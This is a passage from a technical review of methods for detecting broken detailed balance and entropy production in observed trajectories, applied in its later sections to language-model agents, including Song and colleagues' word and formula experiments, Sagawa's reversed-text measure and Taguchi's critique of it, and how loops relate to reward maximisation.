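$$\frac{1}{\bar\tau}\Bigl[\,p_{1H2}\,D(\psi_{1H2}\,\|\,\psi_{2H1}) + p_{2H1}\,D(\psi_{2H1}\,\|\,\psi_{1H2})\Bigr].$$

Here $\psi$ is the distribution of the time spent in $H$, $D$ is the divergence between two such distributions, $p_{1H2}$ is the probability of the sequence 1, $H$, 2, and $\bar\tau$ is the average time per step. The estimate remained positive when the current was zero, and came within 20% of its theoretical value after about 100,000 steps. Away from zero current, 10,000 steps were enough to come within 5%.

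Martínez and colleagues also simulated a molecular motor that burns fuel to climb against a load just heavy enough to stop it on average. The observer could see its position but not its internal state. The waiting times for two steps up in a row differed from those for two steps down, but only when the motor was using fuel.

The same paper contains a more general formula that compares the waits before moves to different destinations, but it can fail. Hartich and Godec (2021), in *Comment on "Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents"*, constructed a motor that obeys detailed balance but moves east or west in two stages, with a hidden state in between, and north or south in one. A move east takes at least two events, so very short waits are rarer before it than before a move north. Because of this difference, the formula gives an entropy production of 1.5 per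 unit of time, although the true value is zero. Hartich and Godec accept the version that Martínez and colleagues used in their examples, which also keeps track of the previous state. An evaluator should therefore compare a passage only with the same passage in the opposite direction.

These methods usually require events that determine the complete state of the system, which is difficult in continuous space. In *Waiting-time based entropy estimators in continuous space without Markovian events*, Fritz and Seifert (2026) prove a bound that doesn't require such events. Their observer knows only when a particle is inside one of two discs. To avoid counting repeated border crossings, they time each trip from the last exit from one disc to the first entry into the other.

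They tested the bound on a simulated particle in a round trap with a sideways push. Trips in the two directions were equally frequent, as with the cameras, so all the evidence came from their durations. When the discs were level with the centre of the trap, the durations matched and the bound was zero. At the best offset from the centre, the two discs recovered more of the entropy production than another method that also counted directed crossings of a line. But the simulated record was 60 million time units long, and the share recovered fell as the push grew stronger.

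### Fluctuations of a current

A current that is steady compared with its own fluctuations requires driving. The *thermodynamic uncertainty relation* makes this precise. If $N$ is the net number of clockwise moves in a time $T$, then

$$e_p \ge \frac{2\langle N\rangle^2}{T\,\mathrm{var}(N)}.$$

Suppose an agent moves at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and goes clockwise with probability 0.8 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2. Then $\langle N\rangle = 0.6\,T$ and $\mathrm{var}(N) = T$. The bound is therefore 0.72, compared with a true value of 0.83.

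If the agent moves exactly once per step instead, the variance falls to $0.64\,T$ and the formula gives 1.13, which exceeds the true value. Fritz, Ertel and Seifert (2024) warn in *Entropy estimation for partially accessible Markov networks based on imperfect observations* that the relation is not a valid bound for processes in discrete time. Most software agents act in numbered steps, so an evaluator should not apply this formula to their logs.

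The bound can also be very loose, and it is zero whenever the current is zero. Seifert cites an analysis of swimming sperm that gave a bound of about 100 units per second, five orders of magnitude below the value expected from the friction of the fluid.

For events without a direction, such as nerve impulses, a related bound uses their regularity. If every move of a hidden process produces an event whichever way it goes, an event count whose variance is below its mean implies driving. If some moves produce an event in only one direction, the variance must be below half the mean to imply driving. This bound again assumes that moves happen at random moments. A scheduler that wakes an agent once an hour produces extremely regular events, but their regularity is evidence about the scheduler, not the agent.

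### One coordinate and CYNAR

For the noisy spiral, each coordinate on its own has exactly the same statistics forwards and backwards, so the observed divergence is zero even for infinitely long sequences. Detecting an arrow of time from one coordinate requires stronger assumptions about the hidden part.

Baiesi and Di Terlizzi (2026), in *CYNAR*, present a method of this kind, published in September 2026 with open-source software. Let $C(t)$ be the average product of two readings of a coordinate taken a time $t$ apart, measured from the mean. The slope of this curve at the shortest delays gives the noise, $D = -\dot C(0)$, and its curvature enters the bound:

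$$e_p \ge -\frac{\ddot C(0)}{D} + D\left\langle\left(\frac{d\log p}{dx}\right)^2\right\rangle.$$

For the spiral with a pull of 1, a sideways push $w$ and $D = 1$, the curve is $C(t) = e^{-t}\cos wt$. Its curvature at zero is $1 - w^2$, so the curvature term is $w^2 - 1$. The other term is 1, so the bound is $w^2$. This is half of the true value $2w^2$, even though the bound is computed from a coordinate that shows no current.

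The formula applies to systems with no inertia, constant noise and a steady state, and the readings must be frequent enough to show the curvature. The weight on a spring has inertia, so its position can oscillate even at equilibrium, and the formula would give a false sign of driving. An agent that follows a plan for several steps has a similar persistence, so a positive result from one of its coordinates could mean only that the model is wrong.

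Baiesi and Di Terlizzi tested the method on simulated systems, typically with a million readings each. For a particle in a trap at equilibrium, they estimated the curvature term at $-1.04 \pm 0.28$; the exact value was $-1.2$. With a sideways push, they estimated it at $3.8 \pm 1.3$; the exact value was 3.6, and the total entropy production was 4.8. In a chaotic system with up to 24 variables, too many for a grid, the curvature term alone was close to the total entropy production.

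An earlier result concerns a model of the hair bundle, a sensor in the bullfrog's ear. From the bundle's position alone, the curvature term recovered about half of the entropy production in the most active regimes. This was about a thousand times what estimates based on the arrow of time had recovered.

### Cross-correlations and soft labels

Under detailed balance, the average product of one quantity now and another a moment later stays the same if you swap the two quantities. An animal that repeatedly gets hungry, forages, eats and rests violates this. If it changes state at every reading, a quarter of all consecutive pairs go from hungry and resting to hungry and foraging, and none go the other way.

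Bao, Ohga and Ito (2026), in *Random Coarse-Graining with Applications to Measuring Irreversibility*, turn this asymmetry into a bound. Take several quantities $O_1, O_2, \dots$ that are never negative and add up to 1 in every state, and let $C_{mn}$ be the average of $O_m(t)\,O_n(t+\tau)$. In a steady state,

$$e_p \ge \frac1\tau\sum_{m,n} C_{mn}\log\frac{C_{mn}}{C_{nm}}.$$

The quantities can be a classifier's probabilities for each label, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single label for every step, but they must depend only on the current state. The same theory covers a detector that makes mistakes. On a ring of four equivalent states, a detector that reports one particular neighbour with probability $\varepsilon$ preserves a share $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$ of the entropy production. This share is 82% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and is never less than half.

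Bao and colleagues also let $O_m$ be the share of a group of particles in box $m$, which can be measured by counting particles in a video without tracking each one. Similarly, frequent counts of the agents in each state could reveal rotation without run identifiers, if the counts follow one small group. If a surplus in room 1 tends to precede a surplus in room 2 but not the reverse, the group is circulating. For independent agents, this asymmetry is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so in a very large group only the average density is visible, and it cannot reveal the rotation.

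### Trained classifiers

Long text logs have too many possible sequences to count. An evaluator can instead cut the runs into clips, reverse half the clips at random, and train a classifier to tell which ones are reversed. The best possible classifier would compute the log ratio $\log[p(\Gamma)/p(\tilde\Gamma)]$ for each clip, and the average of this ratio over the forward clips is the observed divergence. Kim, Bae and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate this kind of quantity in *Learning entropy production via neural networks* (2020). Other researchers have used machine learning to find the current that gives the tightest fluctuation bound.

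An imperfect classifier still gives a valid bound. If it is right on a fraction $a$ of new clips in either direction, the divergence per clip is at least

$$(2a - 1)\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For the ring agent and clips of 15 steps, using the net direction of travel to guess whether a clip runs forward or backward is right about 81% of the time. That gives a lower bound of about 0.9 nats per clip; the true value is 1.5. If the agent is reversible, no classifier can do better than chance on new clips. A classifier that gets 120 of 200 independent clips right is 2.8 standard deviations above chance.

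The evaluator has to remove timestamps, step numbers and phrases such as "as I found earlier" from the clips, since they would reveal the order whatever the agent was doing. Learned representations can reveal it too. If a language model reads the log from start to finish and produces a vector for each entry, each vector contains information about the earlier entries. It is safer to reverse the raw entries first, then compute each vector from its entry alone.

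### What each method assumes

The table draws mainly on Seifert's review. Every method in it also requires a stationary process.

| Method | What the log must contain | Main further assumptions | Result is zero when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer sequences | Labels in order | Labels depend only on the current state | Every sequence is as common as its reverse |
| Waiting times | Times of events, with both directions visible | Events fix the full state, or are crossings in continuous space without inertia | Order and timing are both symmetric |
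| Current fluctuations | A directed count | Moves at random moments, or continuous motion without inertia | The net current is zero |
| CYNAR | Frequent numerical readings | No inertia, constant noise | The correlation curve looks like one at equilibrium |
| Cross-correlations | Several quantities at two times | Quantities depend only on the current state | Swapping the quantities makes no difference |
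| Classifier | Many clips | Independent test clips without clues to the order | The classifier does no better than chance |

### Why reversible data give positive estimates

A *plug-in estimate* puts observed frequencies into the formula for a divergence. As with the estimate summed over loops, chance differences between the counts make it positive even for reversible data. If the process is reversible and the $n$ sequences are drawn independently, each mirror-image pair adds about $2/n$ nats to the estimate of $D_k$ on average. With ten labels there are 450 mirror-image pairs of triples, so 30,000 triples would give a false value of about 0.03 nats. For sequences of five labels there are 49,500 pairs, and 30,000 sequences would be too few for a useful estimate.

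Finer time resolution causes a similar problem for waiting times, because each bin of the histogram contains fewer events. Fritz and colleagues found in simulations that estimates converge more slowly at higher resolution, and they suggest coarser resolution may be better for short records. Methods that square an estimated current also have a positive bias. CYNAR is the difference of two terms, so near equilibrium its errors can fall on either side of zero.

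Showing that an estimate differs from zero is therefore not enough. Martínez and colleagues tested their simulated estimates against zero, which was safe because they knew the true answer. With real data, the evaluator needs to compare the estimate with those from reversible surrogates of the same size.

Shuffled readings, as in the red blood cell study, are a poor substitute because shuffling also destroys any tendency to stay in one state, which changes the bias. For waiting times, one can pool the durations of passages in both directions and randomly reassign them to the two directions. This keeps the number of passages and the overall spread of durations, and removes only the difference between directions that is being tested.

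### Reporting a null result

Suppose an agent in a ring of three rooms makes 1,230 clockwise moves and 1,170 anticlockwise ones in 3,000 steps, and stays put the rest of the time. The difference is 60, with a standard deviation of 49, so there is no significant rotation. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from $-36$ to 156. At the upper end, the clockwise probability exceeds the anticlockwise one by $156/3{,}000 = 0.052$, which corresponds to an entropy production of 0.007 nats per step. A useful report would state:

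> If the agent is memoryless, has the same bias at every doorway, and is recorded once per step, its entropy production is below 0.007 nats per step (95% confidence).

The evaluator should also work out beforehand how weak a rotation the record could detect. For a weak bias round a single loop, the squared $z$-score of the difference averages about $n e_p/2$ after $n$ steps. To find the rotation nine times out of ten at the 5% level, the expected $z$ has to be about 3.24, so

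$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 3.24^2}{e_p} \approx \frac{21}{e_p}.$$

The ring agent produces 0.10 nats of entropy per step and needs about 210 steps. An agent with a quarter of the ring agent's bias produces a sixteenth of the entropy and needs about 3,300 steps, slightly more than this record contains.

When there are many states, hidden variables or a classifier, the evaluator can use simulation instead of the formula. The evaluator simulates a family of agents with increasing rotation, applies the same labels and analysis to each, and finds the rotation strength at which 95% of the simulated records give a larger estimate than the real one. That strength is the upper limit for this family of agents and these labels, but it doesn't limit rotation that the labels hide. For the evenly spaced cameras, the simulated records would look the same at every strength, so the method would give no upper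 limit.

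## Tests on language models and the agents built from them

A *language model* writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing it from probabilities it computes from all the text so far. Because the text only gets longer, the model cannot return to an earlier state as a cell or a walker can. Researchers have found two ways around this problem. One is to record only short answers that may recur, such as single words, and count the moves between them. The other is to keep the whole text and compare its probability with that of the same text in reverse order.

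### Words and formulas as states

In *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, Zhuo-Yang Song, Qing-Hong Cao and colleagues counted a model's moves from one word to another. They gave the model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and asked for another such word. WIZARDS might lead to BUZZY, for example. Each word is a state and each answer is a transition. The model sees only the current word, so the process has no memory of earlier ones.

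Three models each gave 20,000 answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave 645 different valid words, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 13, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 5. Claude's answers cannot be used to test detailed balance, because all the two-way transitions are between ATTITUDE and one of three other words, so they form no loop. GPT-5 nano's answers contain 140 triplets of words with transitions in both directions between every pair, and the loop sums of these triplets agree with zero within their errors.

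Their other main experiment used an agent that searches for a formula to fit a set of measurements. The agent shows a language model an earlier formula and asks for new candidates. Each formula is a state, and the record contains 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas, produced by several models. The record has 620 triplets, whose loop sums are also roughly consistent with zero.

In this experiment, Song and colleagues set the agent to pick the next formula almost at random from its database, rather than always continuing from its latest answer, so they could sample the whole range of states. Loop sums are still valid here, but they describe how the models respond to a formula, not the path a normal search would take.

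### How they fit a potential

Let $P_{ab}$ be the probability of moving from state $a$ to state $b$. Song and colleagues look for the potential $V$ that minimises

$$S = \sum_{a,b} P_{ab}\, e^{-(V_a - V_b)/2}.$$

Moves to a lower potential add little to this sum, and moves to a higher one add a lot. For a single pair of states with $x = V_a - V_b$, the two terms are $P_{ab}e^{-x/2} + P_{ba}e^{x/2}$. Their total is smallest when

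$$x = \log\frac{P_{ab}}{P_{ba}},$$

which is the potential difference that detailed balance requires. When the loop sums are not all zero, the fit is a compromise between the pairs.

To judge the fit, they compare the measured log-ratios with the fitted potential differences and compute the correlation $r$. For the formula agent, $r$ was 0.92. But the fit has an adjustable number for every state, so it can produce some correlation even from random data. Song and colleagues therefore put two controls through the same procedure:

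- The *floor* keeps the number of moves out of each state but sends each move to a random destination.
- The *ceiling* is a simulation with the same number of moves, drawn from transition probabilities that they designed to obey detailed balance.

They ran three more tasks with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and built two agents whose states have no meaning. In each, the model receives a string of random integers and predicts the next integer, which a program then uses as the seed for a new random string.

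| Task | States | Two-way pairs | $r$ | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting | 7,484 | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words whose letters sum to 100 (GPT-5 nano) | 645 | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Words whose letter sum is divisible by 10 | 69 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Integers whose digits sum to 15 | 41 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 206 | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
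| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 66 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 nano) | 64 | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

The random-string agents are a useful control. Their loop sums clearly differ from zero, so having a language model choose the next state does not guarantee detailed balance, and the procedure can detect violations of it.

The results from the three extra tasks are less convincing. The highest correlation, 0.84, comes from seven pairs, which can contain at most three independent loops. An ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.98, which includes the floor of 0.52. The task with by far the most pairs gave a correlation of 0.58, closer to those of the random-string agents than to that of the formula agent.

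### What the correlation leaves open

Song and colleagues stress that $r$ is a continuous measure of fit, not a pass mark. Even a high value is compatible with some rotation. At $r = 0.92$, the scatter of the log-ratios around the fit is about 0.43 times the spread of the fitted potential differences. If that spread were 3 nats, the scatter would be 1.3 nats, more than twice the log-ratio of 0.51 at each doorway for the agent that circles three rooms with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3.

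Sampling noise explains some of the scatter. To check whether it explains all of it, one can use $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom, roughly the average squared deviation from the fit in units of the expected squared error. For the formula agent, Song and colleagues report a value of about 0.85 using all the states. When they kept only states with at least 50 recorded departures, it rose to about 1.2, and $r$ fell to 0.82. With the 615 remaining pairs, 1.2 would be about 3.5 standard deviations above 1 if the errors were independent and correctly estimated.

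They attribute this to fitting the potential to all the data, which makes it match the best-sampled states less closely. That may be right, but a small violation of detailed balance, hidden by noise in the sparser data, would produce the same pattern. Fitting a new potential to the well-sampled states alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

Sparse data also make the loop sums imprecise. The formula agent's record averages 2.3 observations per distinct transition, and GPT-5 nano's word record averages 2.1. If each of the six transitions in a triplet occurs twice, the standard error of its loop sum is $\sqrt{6/2} \approx 1.7$. The ring agent's loop sum of 1.53 would be indistinguishable from noise in such a triplet, although a consistent violation might be detectable across hundreds of triplets. The random-string agent based on GPT-5 nano had about 7.6 observations per distinct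 transition, which made its violations easier to detect.

### Pairs seen in one direction only

The main correlation for the formula agent uses 1,317 pairs with traffic in both directions. It excludes another 18,935 pairs with traffic in only one direction, so it covers about 6.5% of all connected pairs and misses those where a strong one-way flow would show up.

Song and colleagues check the one-way pairs with an inequality. Suppose the record contains $n_{ab}$ moves from $a$ to $b$ and none back, and let $n_a$ and $n_b$ be the total numbers of departures from each state. The probability of the missing move is then presumably below $1/n_b$. Under detailed balance, this gives

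$$V_a - V_b > \log\frac{n_{ab}/n_a}{1/n_b} = \log\frac{n_{ab}\,n_b}{n_a}.$$

They find that the one-way pairs mostly satisfy this inequality. To see how much that adds, consider a loop $a \to b \to c \to a$ in which all the traffic goes one way. The potential differences sum to zero round the loop, and the numbers of departures cancel, so the three inequalities together require

$$0 > \log(n_{ab}\,n_{bc}\,n_{ca}).$$

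If each move occurs ten times, the right-hand side is 6.9 and at least one inequality must fail by a wide margin. If each move occurs only once, the right-hand side is zero and the failure is as small as it can be. The check could therefore detect a one-way loop whose moves were each observed many times, but not one whose moves were each observed once. Most of the one-way pairs in both experiments come from a single observation.

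Fitting also makes the inequality easier to satisfy. A one-way move adds the term $P_{ab}e^{-x/2}$ to the sum $S$ with no opposing term, so minimising $S$ pushes $V_a$ above $V_b$, which the inequality usually requires. The threshold is not a strict limit, because a move with probability $1/n_b$ has a 37% chance of not appearing in $n_b$ attempts. A 95% upper limit on the probability of an unseen move would be about $3/n_b$.

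The one-way pairs are not evidence against detailed balance. The formula agent left each state fewer than seven times on average, so most return moves would be missing from the record even if detailed balance held exactly. For the large majority of connected pairs, the data provide little evidence for or against it.

### A model that ignores its prompt

Song and colleagues interpret detailed balance as a sign that language models implicitly learn a potential function, rather than general sets of rules and strategies. They say the potential reflects the model's estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and that this global estimate keeps the model from going in circles. But a much simpler model also obeys detailed balance.

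Suppose a model ignores its prompt and draws every answer from the same distribution $q$. Then $P_{ab} = q_b$ for every prompt $a$. The long-run frequencies are $p = q$, and

$$p_a P_{ab} = q_a q_b = p_b P_{ba}.$$

Detailed balance holds exactly, with the potential $V_a = -\log q_a$, which ranks words by how often the model produces them. This doesn't require the model's output to depend on how far any word is from a goal, or even on which word it has just received.

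The result survives when the analyst discards answers that repeat the prompt, as Song and colleagues do. The transition probabilities become $q_b/(1 - q_a)$, and detailed balance holds with $p_a$ proportional to $q_a(1 - q_a)$. It also survives if the model favours answers that resemble the prompt. Let $s_{ab}$ be a measure of similarity that is the same in both directions, and let

$$P_{ab} = \frac{q_b\,s_{ab}}{Z_a}, \qquad Z_a = \sum_c q_c\,s_{ac}.$$

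If $p_a$ is proportional to $q_a Z_a$, the flow from $a$ to $b$ is proportional to $q_a q_b s_{ab}$, which is the same in both directions. A model that is more likely to produce certain words, and more likely to produce words similar to the current one, therefore satisfies detailed balance exactly.

The ceiling control is close to a model that ignores its prompt. Song and colleagues draw each move from $a$ to $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{V_a - V_b}$, allowing only destinations reached from $a$ in the real record. $V_a$ is the same for every destination, so it cancels, and only the list of allowed destinations depends on the prompt. If the real record has moves from $a$ to $b$ but none from $b$ to $a$, the simulation cannot move from $b$ to $a$ either, so the ceiling does not strictly obey detailed balance.

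Claude's answers in the word task look much like those of a model whose output doesn't depend on its prompt. It answered ATTITUDE in 3,521 of 3,595 attempts starting from TURKEY, and in every attempt starting from PERSONAL and PROBLEM. Song and colleagues also started 100 chains of ten steps from varied strings, including meaningless ones such as TTTTT. ATTITUDE appeared in 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's. Song and colleagues interpret this as a property of the potential landscape, but a model that tends to give the same answer whatever the prompt would produce the same result.

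GPT-5 nano's answers were more varied, and the correlation alone doesn't show how much they depended on the prompt. An analyst can check this by comparing the distribution of answers after different prompts. If the distributions are the same, detailed balance is guaranteed, so finding it is not evidence of how the model searches. The random-string agents' failure shows only that some ways of responding to a prompt break detailed balance, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5 nano's answers depended on the prompt.

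### Repetition without a current

Gemini often alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. Other models do something similar with whole sentences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts settled into alternating between two groups of similar wordings, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between prompts or between models.

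This back-and-forth between two states carries no net current, even though it repeats. Wang, Li and colleagues also measured how well a model could predict each paraphrase from the one before it and from the one after it. The backward predictions started out much worse than the forward ones but became nearly as good, as one would expect if the alternation looks similar in both directions.

### Entropy production for models with memory

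When a model writes a long text, each token can depend on everything before it. Estimating the probabilities of such long histories from counts is hopeless, but a language model supplies them directly. Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, uses this to define entropy production for a text of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. For a standard language model, the definition is

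$$\sigma = \log\frac{P(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T)}{P(y_T, y_{T-1}, \dots, y_1)}, \qquad S = \langle\sigma\rangle,$$

where the average covers texts that the model itself writes. To compute $\sigma$, one runs the text through the model, runs the reversed text through the same model, and subtracts the log-probabilities.

Adding the model's internal summary of the past to the state can make the process Markov, but Sagawa shows why this approach can fail. Suppose the summary starts at 0 and changes from $h$ to $2h + 3y$ after each token $y$. Reading $y_1$ and then $y_2$ gives the summaries $3y_1$ and $6y_1 + 3y_2$. Reading the tokens in the opposite order gives $3y_2$ and $6y_2 + 3y_1$. Because reversing the tokens does not reverse the sequence of summaries, the entropy production of the combined state can be infinite while that of the tokens stays finite. In *Transformers*, the design behind most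 language models, the stored record of past tokens also grows with every step, which is a further problem.

Reversing the tokens mostly tests grammar. The reverse of "This is a book" is "book a is This", to which any model of English assigns a very low probability. Sagawa generated 516 texts of 120 tokens with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and found a large entropy production dominated by this effect. When he reversed the order of the sentences but kept the word order within each one, the entropy production was much smaller but still positive on average.

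A positive value may arise without a lasting current. Each text starts from the same blank state, so the process is not stationary, and the opening sentences may differ from later ones for that reason alone.

### Stories in reverse

Sagawa also tested whether the sentence-level quantity responds to the order of events. Five language models each wrote 100 four-sentence stories in which events follow one another, and 100 four-sentence texts made of unrelated facts. In one story, a glass slips from a hand, falls, breaks and leaves a stain. In one of the unrelated texts, a library lends an atlas, hosts a chess tournament, displays photographs and receives a shelf. Reversing the sentences puts effects before causes in the story but hardly changes the meaning of the library text.

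With GPT-2 as the judge, $\sigma$ per token was significantly larger for the stories in three of the five collections. In those three, a randomly chosen story has a larger value than a randomly chosen unrelated text 63% to 73% of the time. The other two collections showed weak differences in the same direction. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a model about 30 times larger, all five differences were significant, and the story had the larger value 58% to 78% of the time. The weakest result had $p = 0.045$, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five collections. When Sagawa reversed individual tokens, the direction of the difference depended on which model had written the texts.

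The sentence-level result is consistent enough to suggest that both models are sensitive to the order of events in a story. Sagawa does not present it as a general measure of causality, since chronological order and storytelling conventions could also contribute. It also has little bearing on whether a model climbs an objective, because a glass breaks in the same irreversible order whatever the narrator is trying to achieve. Other models wrote the stories, so the stories' average $\sigma$ is not the entropy production of the judging model's own behavior.

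### Taguchi's reply and the leading space

Taguchi re-examined these texts in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (November 2026). He computed the sentence-level quantity for all 24 orders of the four sentences and ranked the original order among them on a scale from 0 to 1. A median rank above 0.5 for the unrelated facts shows that the judging model is biased toward the original order even when no events connect the sentences. If the median rank is higher still for the stories, the difference is the effect of causal order. Taguchi divides this difference by the amount by which the stories' median rank exceeds 0.5 and calls the result the *causal share*.

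For Qwen3-4B-Base, the median rank was 0.021 above the middle for unrelated facts and a further 0.292 higher for stories. The causal share is therefore $0.292/(0.021 + 0.292) \approx 93\%$. Across five judging models, the share on Sagawa's texts ranged from 71% to 93%.

These figures depend on whether each text starts with a space. Many language models use a different token for a word at the start of a text than for the same word after a space. Sagawa put a space before each text so that the first sentence would be tokenized like the others. Without it, swapping the first two sentences of the glass story leaves a space at the start of the text and none between the sentences: " The glass fell to the floor.The glass slipped from Alice's hand." When Taguchi left out the leading space, the causal share fell to between 10% and 19% on Sagawa's texts, and to between 0% and 21% across all the texts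 he tested.

The missing space penalises every order that doesn't begin with the original first sentence, whether or not the text tells a story. The original order isn't penalised, so it ranks high in both groups and the difference between them almost disappears. Taguchi himself had left out the space in an earlier version of his paper, which reached the opposite conclusion and which he withdrew.

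He argues that the result depends on a choice that the quantity's definition leaves open. He is right, but the choices are not equally sensible, because leaving out the space gives the model token sequences it would not normally receive. When Taguchi rearranged the sentences as ordinary text and then tokenized each new order, the share on Sagawa's texts returned to between 62% and 93%. This differs slightly from Sagawa's definition, because the first token of a sentence can change with its position. An evaluator who reverses a raw log before encoding it should therefore also check that the reversed text is well formed.

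Taguchi also addressed Sagawa's concern that only the instructions to the writing models defined which texts were causal. He first fixed the causal links between the sentences, then had models write texts to match, and kept a text only if two models from other companies recovered those links. In the 847 texts he kept, the original order again ranked higher for causal texts.

### The masked-model comparison

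Taguchi's broader argument uses *masked language models*, which can fill in a text's missing tokens in any order. He computed each text's log-probability twice, once filling it in from left to right and once from right to left, and took the difference per token. If the model's predictions all come from one consistent probability distribution, this difference is zero for every text. Taguchi therefore regards it as closer to an entropy production than Sagawa's quantity, which he says has no such zero for an individual text.

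In two masked models, LLaDA and iLLaDA, the left-right difference hardly separated stories from unrelated facts, but reversing the sentences separated them clearly. Taguchi concludes that a quantity's ability to separate the two kinds of text is not evidence that it is an entropy production.

The conclusion is sound, because many quantities could differ between stories and lists of facts. But the comparison does not show that Sagawa's quantity fails to measure irreversibility. Suppose an agent always walks clockwise through three rooms. The probability of the path A, B, C is the same whether we multiply the probabilities from the first room to the last or from the last to the first, because both calculations describe the same path. The left-right difference is therefore zero, even though the process is one of the most irreversible possible. That difference measures whether a model's predictions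 are consistent with one another. To detect the rotation, we have to compare the path A, B, C with the path C, B, A, which is the kind of comparison Sagawa makes.

Sagawa's quantity $\sigma$ also has a natural zero. If a process is reversible, every path is as probable as its reversal, so $\sigma$ is zero for each path. The weakness of the story experiment is instead that the texts did not come from the judging model and their order reflects the events they describe.

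### Choosing states when the context keeps growing

None of these experiments tests a tool-using agent over a long task. Such an agent might edit files, run tests and add all the output to its *context*, the text that the language model reads before each step. If the state is the full context, no state recurs, because the context grows at every step whatever the agent is doing. Steady ascent then holds trivially, with context length as the objective, and detailed balance fails trivially because no transition has a reverse.

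The evaluator therefore needs broader states that can recur. Several studies from 2026 construct such states for other purposes:

- *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact state diagrams from agent logs in eight datasets and uses them to predict an agent's next step and its failures.
- *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort an agent's actions and observations into categories, then learns a Markov chain from them. Its main example is agents that probe computer systems for security weaknesses.
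- *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) treats each type of tool call as a state and pools the transitions from ten simulated worlds. It includes a transition only if its starting state has at least 20 visits.

Labels of this kind can create a loop that gives no information about the agent's choices. In the simulated worlds, for example, an agent stops when it has finished its turn, and the surrounding software later wakes it. Any loop that passes through "stop" and "wake" includes a step the agent did not choose and a step with no natural reverse.

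The next label usually also depends on earlier steps, not just on the current label. An agent that has run the tests three times may act differently from one that has run them once, because its context contains the earlier results. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) builds some of the necessary checks into a procedure for estimating reliability. The procedure groups similar steps into states, tests whether the previous two states predict the next one better than the current state alone, and looks for signs that the transition probabilities change during a run. The paper validates the procedure on controlled traces and leaves raw logs from two widely used agent benchmarks for future work. In its model, every run ends in success or failure and stays there, so there is no lasting current to measure, but loop sums can still be computed among the intermediate states.

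### An experiment with restored states

Song and colleagues avoid most of the memory problem by starting each request afresh. They argue that this is realistic, because agents on very long tasks have to condense their history into a shorter record before continuing. An evaluator could apply the same idea to a tool-using agent:

1. Choose a few situations that the agent can move between in either direction, such as a program with one of three configurations. Save the files for each, along with a short note that replaces the context and contains no dates or step numbers.
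2. Start many fresh copies of the agent from each situation, and record the next situation that each copy reaches.
3. Check that the next situation depends on the starting one. If it doesn't, the agent is behaving like the model that ignores its prompt, and detailed balance is guaranteed apart from chance.
4. Compute the loop sum and its error from the counts.
5. Repeat the experiment with different earlier histories in the context. If the transition probabilities change, the chosen state leaves out something that affects the agent's behavior.

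The test can require many runs. Detecting a loop sum of 1.53 nine times out of ten at the 5% significance level requires a standard error of about 0.47, so each of the six transitions between three situations must occur about 27 times. If each transition has a probability of 5%, the evaluator needs 540 runs from each situation, or 1,620 in total. By comparison, GPT-5 nano's word record contains about 30 answers per word.

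Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. A loop that includes such an action has an infinite loop sum for that reason alone, whatever the agent wants. Song and colleagues caution that when a state involves too many tool calls and interactions with the outside world, it no longer makes sense to treat the transitions as the language model's own. The evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing situations that differ only in ways the agent can freely reverse.

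## What a loop or a potential says about the agent's reward

An agent can collect the same reward on every lap, so a loop in its behavior doesn't show that it isn't maximising reward. Suppose an agent on a ring earns 1 for each clockwise step and nothing for any other move. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking clockwise forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and no policy can earn more. This policy is optimal even though it has a strong current and an infinite loop sum.

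Any other fixed routine is also optimal for some reward. If a rule picks one action in each state, a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for breaking it makes following the rule optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions such rewards, along with a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. The hypothesis that an agent maximises some reward therefore excludes no policy by itself. A loop can count against it only if the analyst limits what the reward may depend on.

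### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the reward depends only on which room the agent is in, and the agent fully controls its next move and can stay put. Lapping a ring of rooms is then optimal only if all the rooms give the same reward. Let $M$ be the highest reward on the ring. An agent in a room with reward $M$ can stay there for a return of $M/(1-\gamma)$. Lapping never gives more than $M$ in one step, and it gives less in any room with a lower reward. For example, if three rooms have rewards 1, 1 and 0.9 and $\gamma = 0.9$, lapping from the first room is worth 9.70 and staying there is worth 10. If all the rooms have the same reward, lapping is as good as staying, but any penalty for moving would make it worse.

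If the agent has to move at every step but can always step back, a similar argument applies to its long-run average reward. Lapping earns the average reward of the rooms in the loop. If we give each doorway the mean reward of the two rooms it joins, the average over the doorways is the same. Going back and forth through the best doorway therefore earns at least as much as lapping.

Most agents make some choices at random. A common model is a *soft-optimal* agent, which maximises its discounted reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. Let $V(s)$ be the most that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward, including the entropy bonus. Cao and colleagues give its policy as

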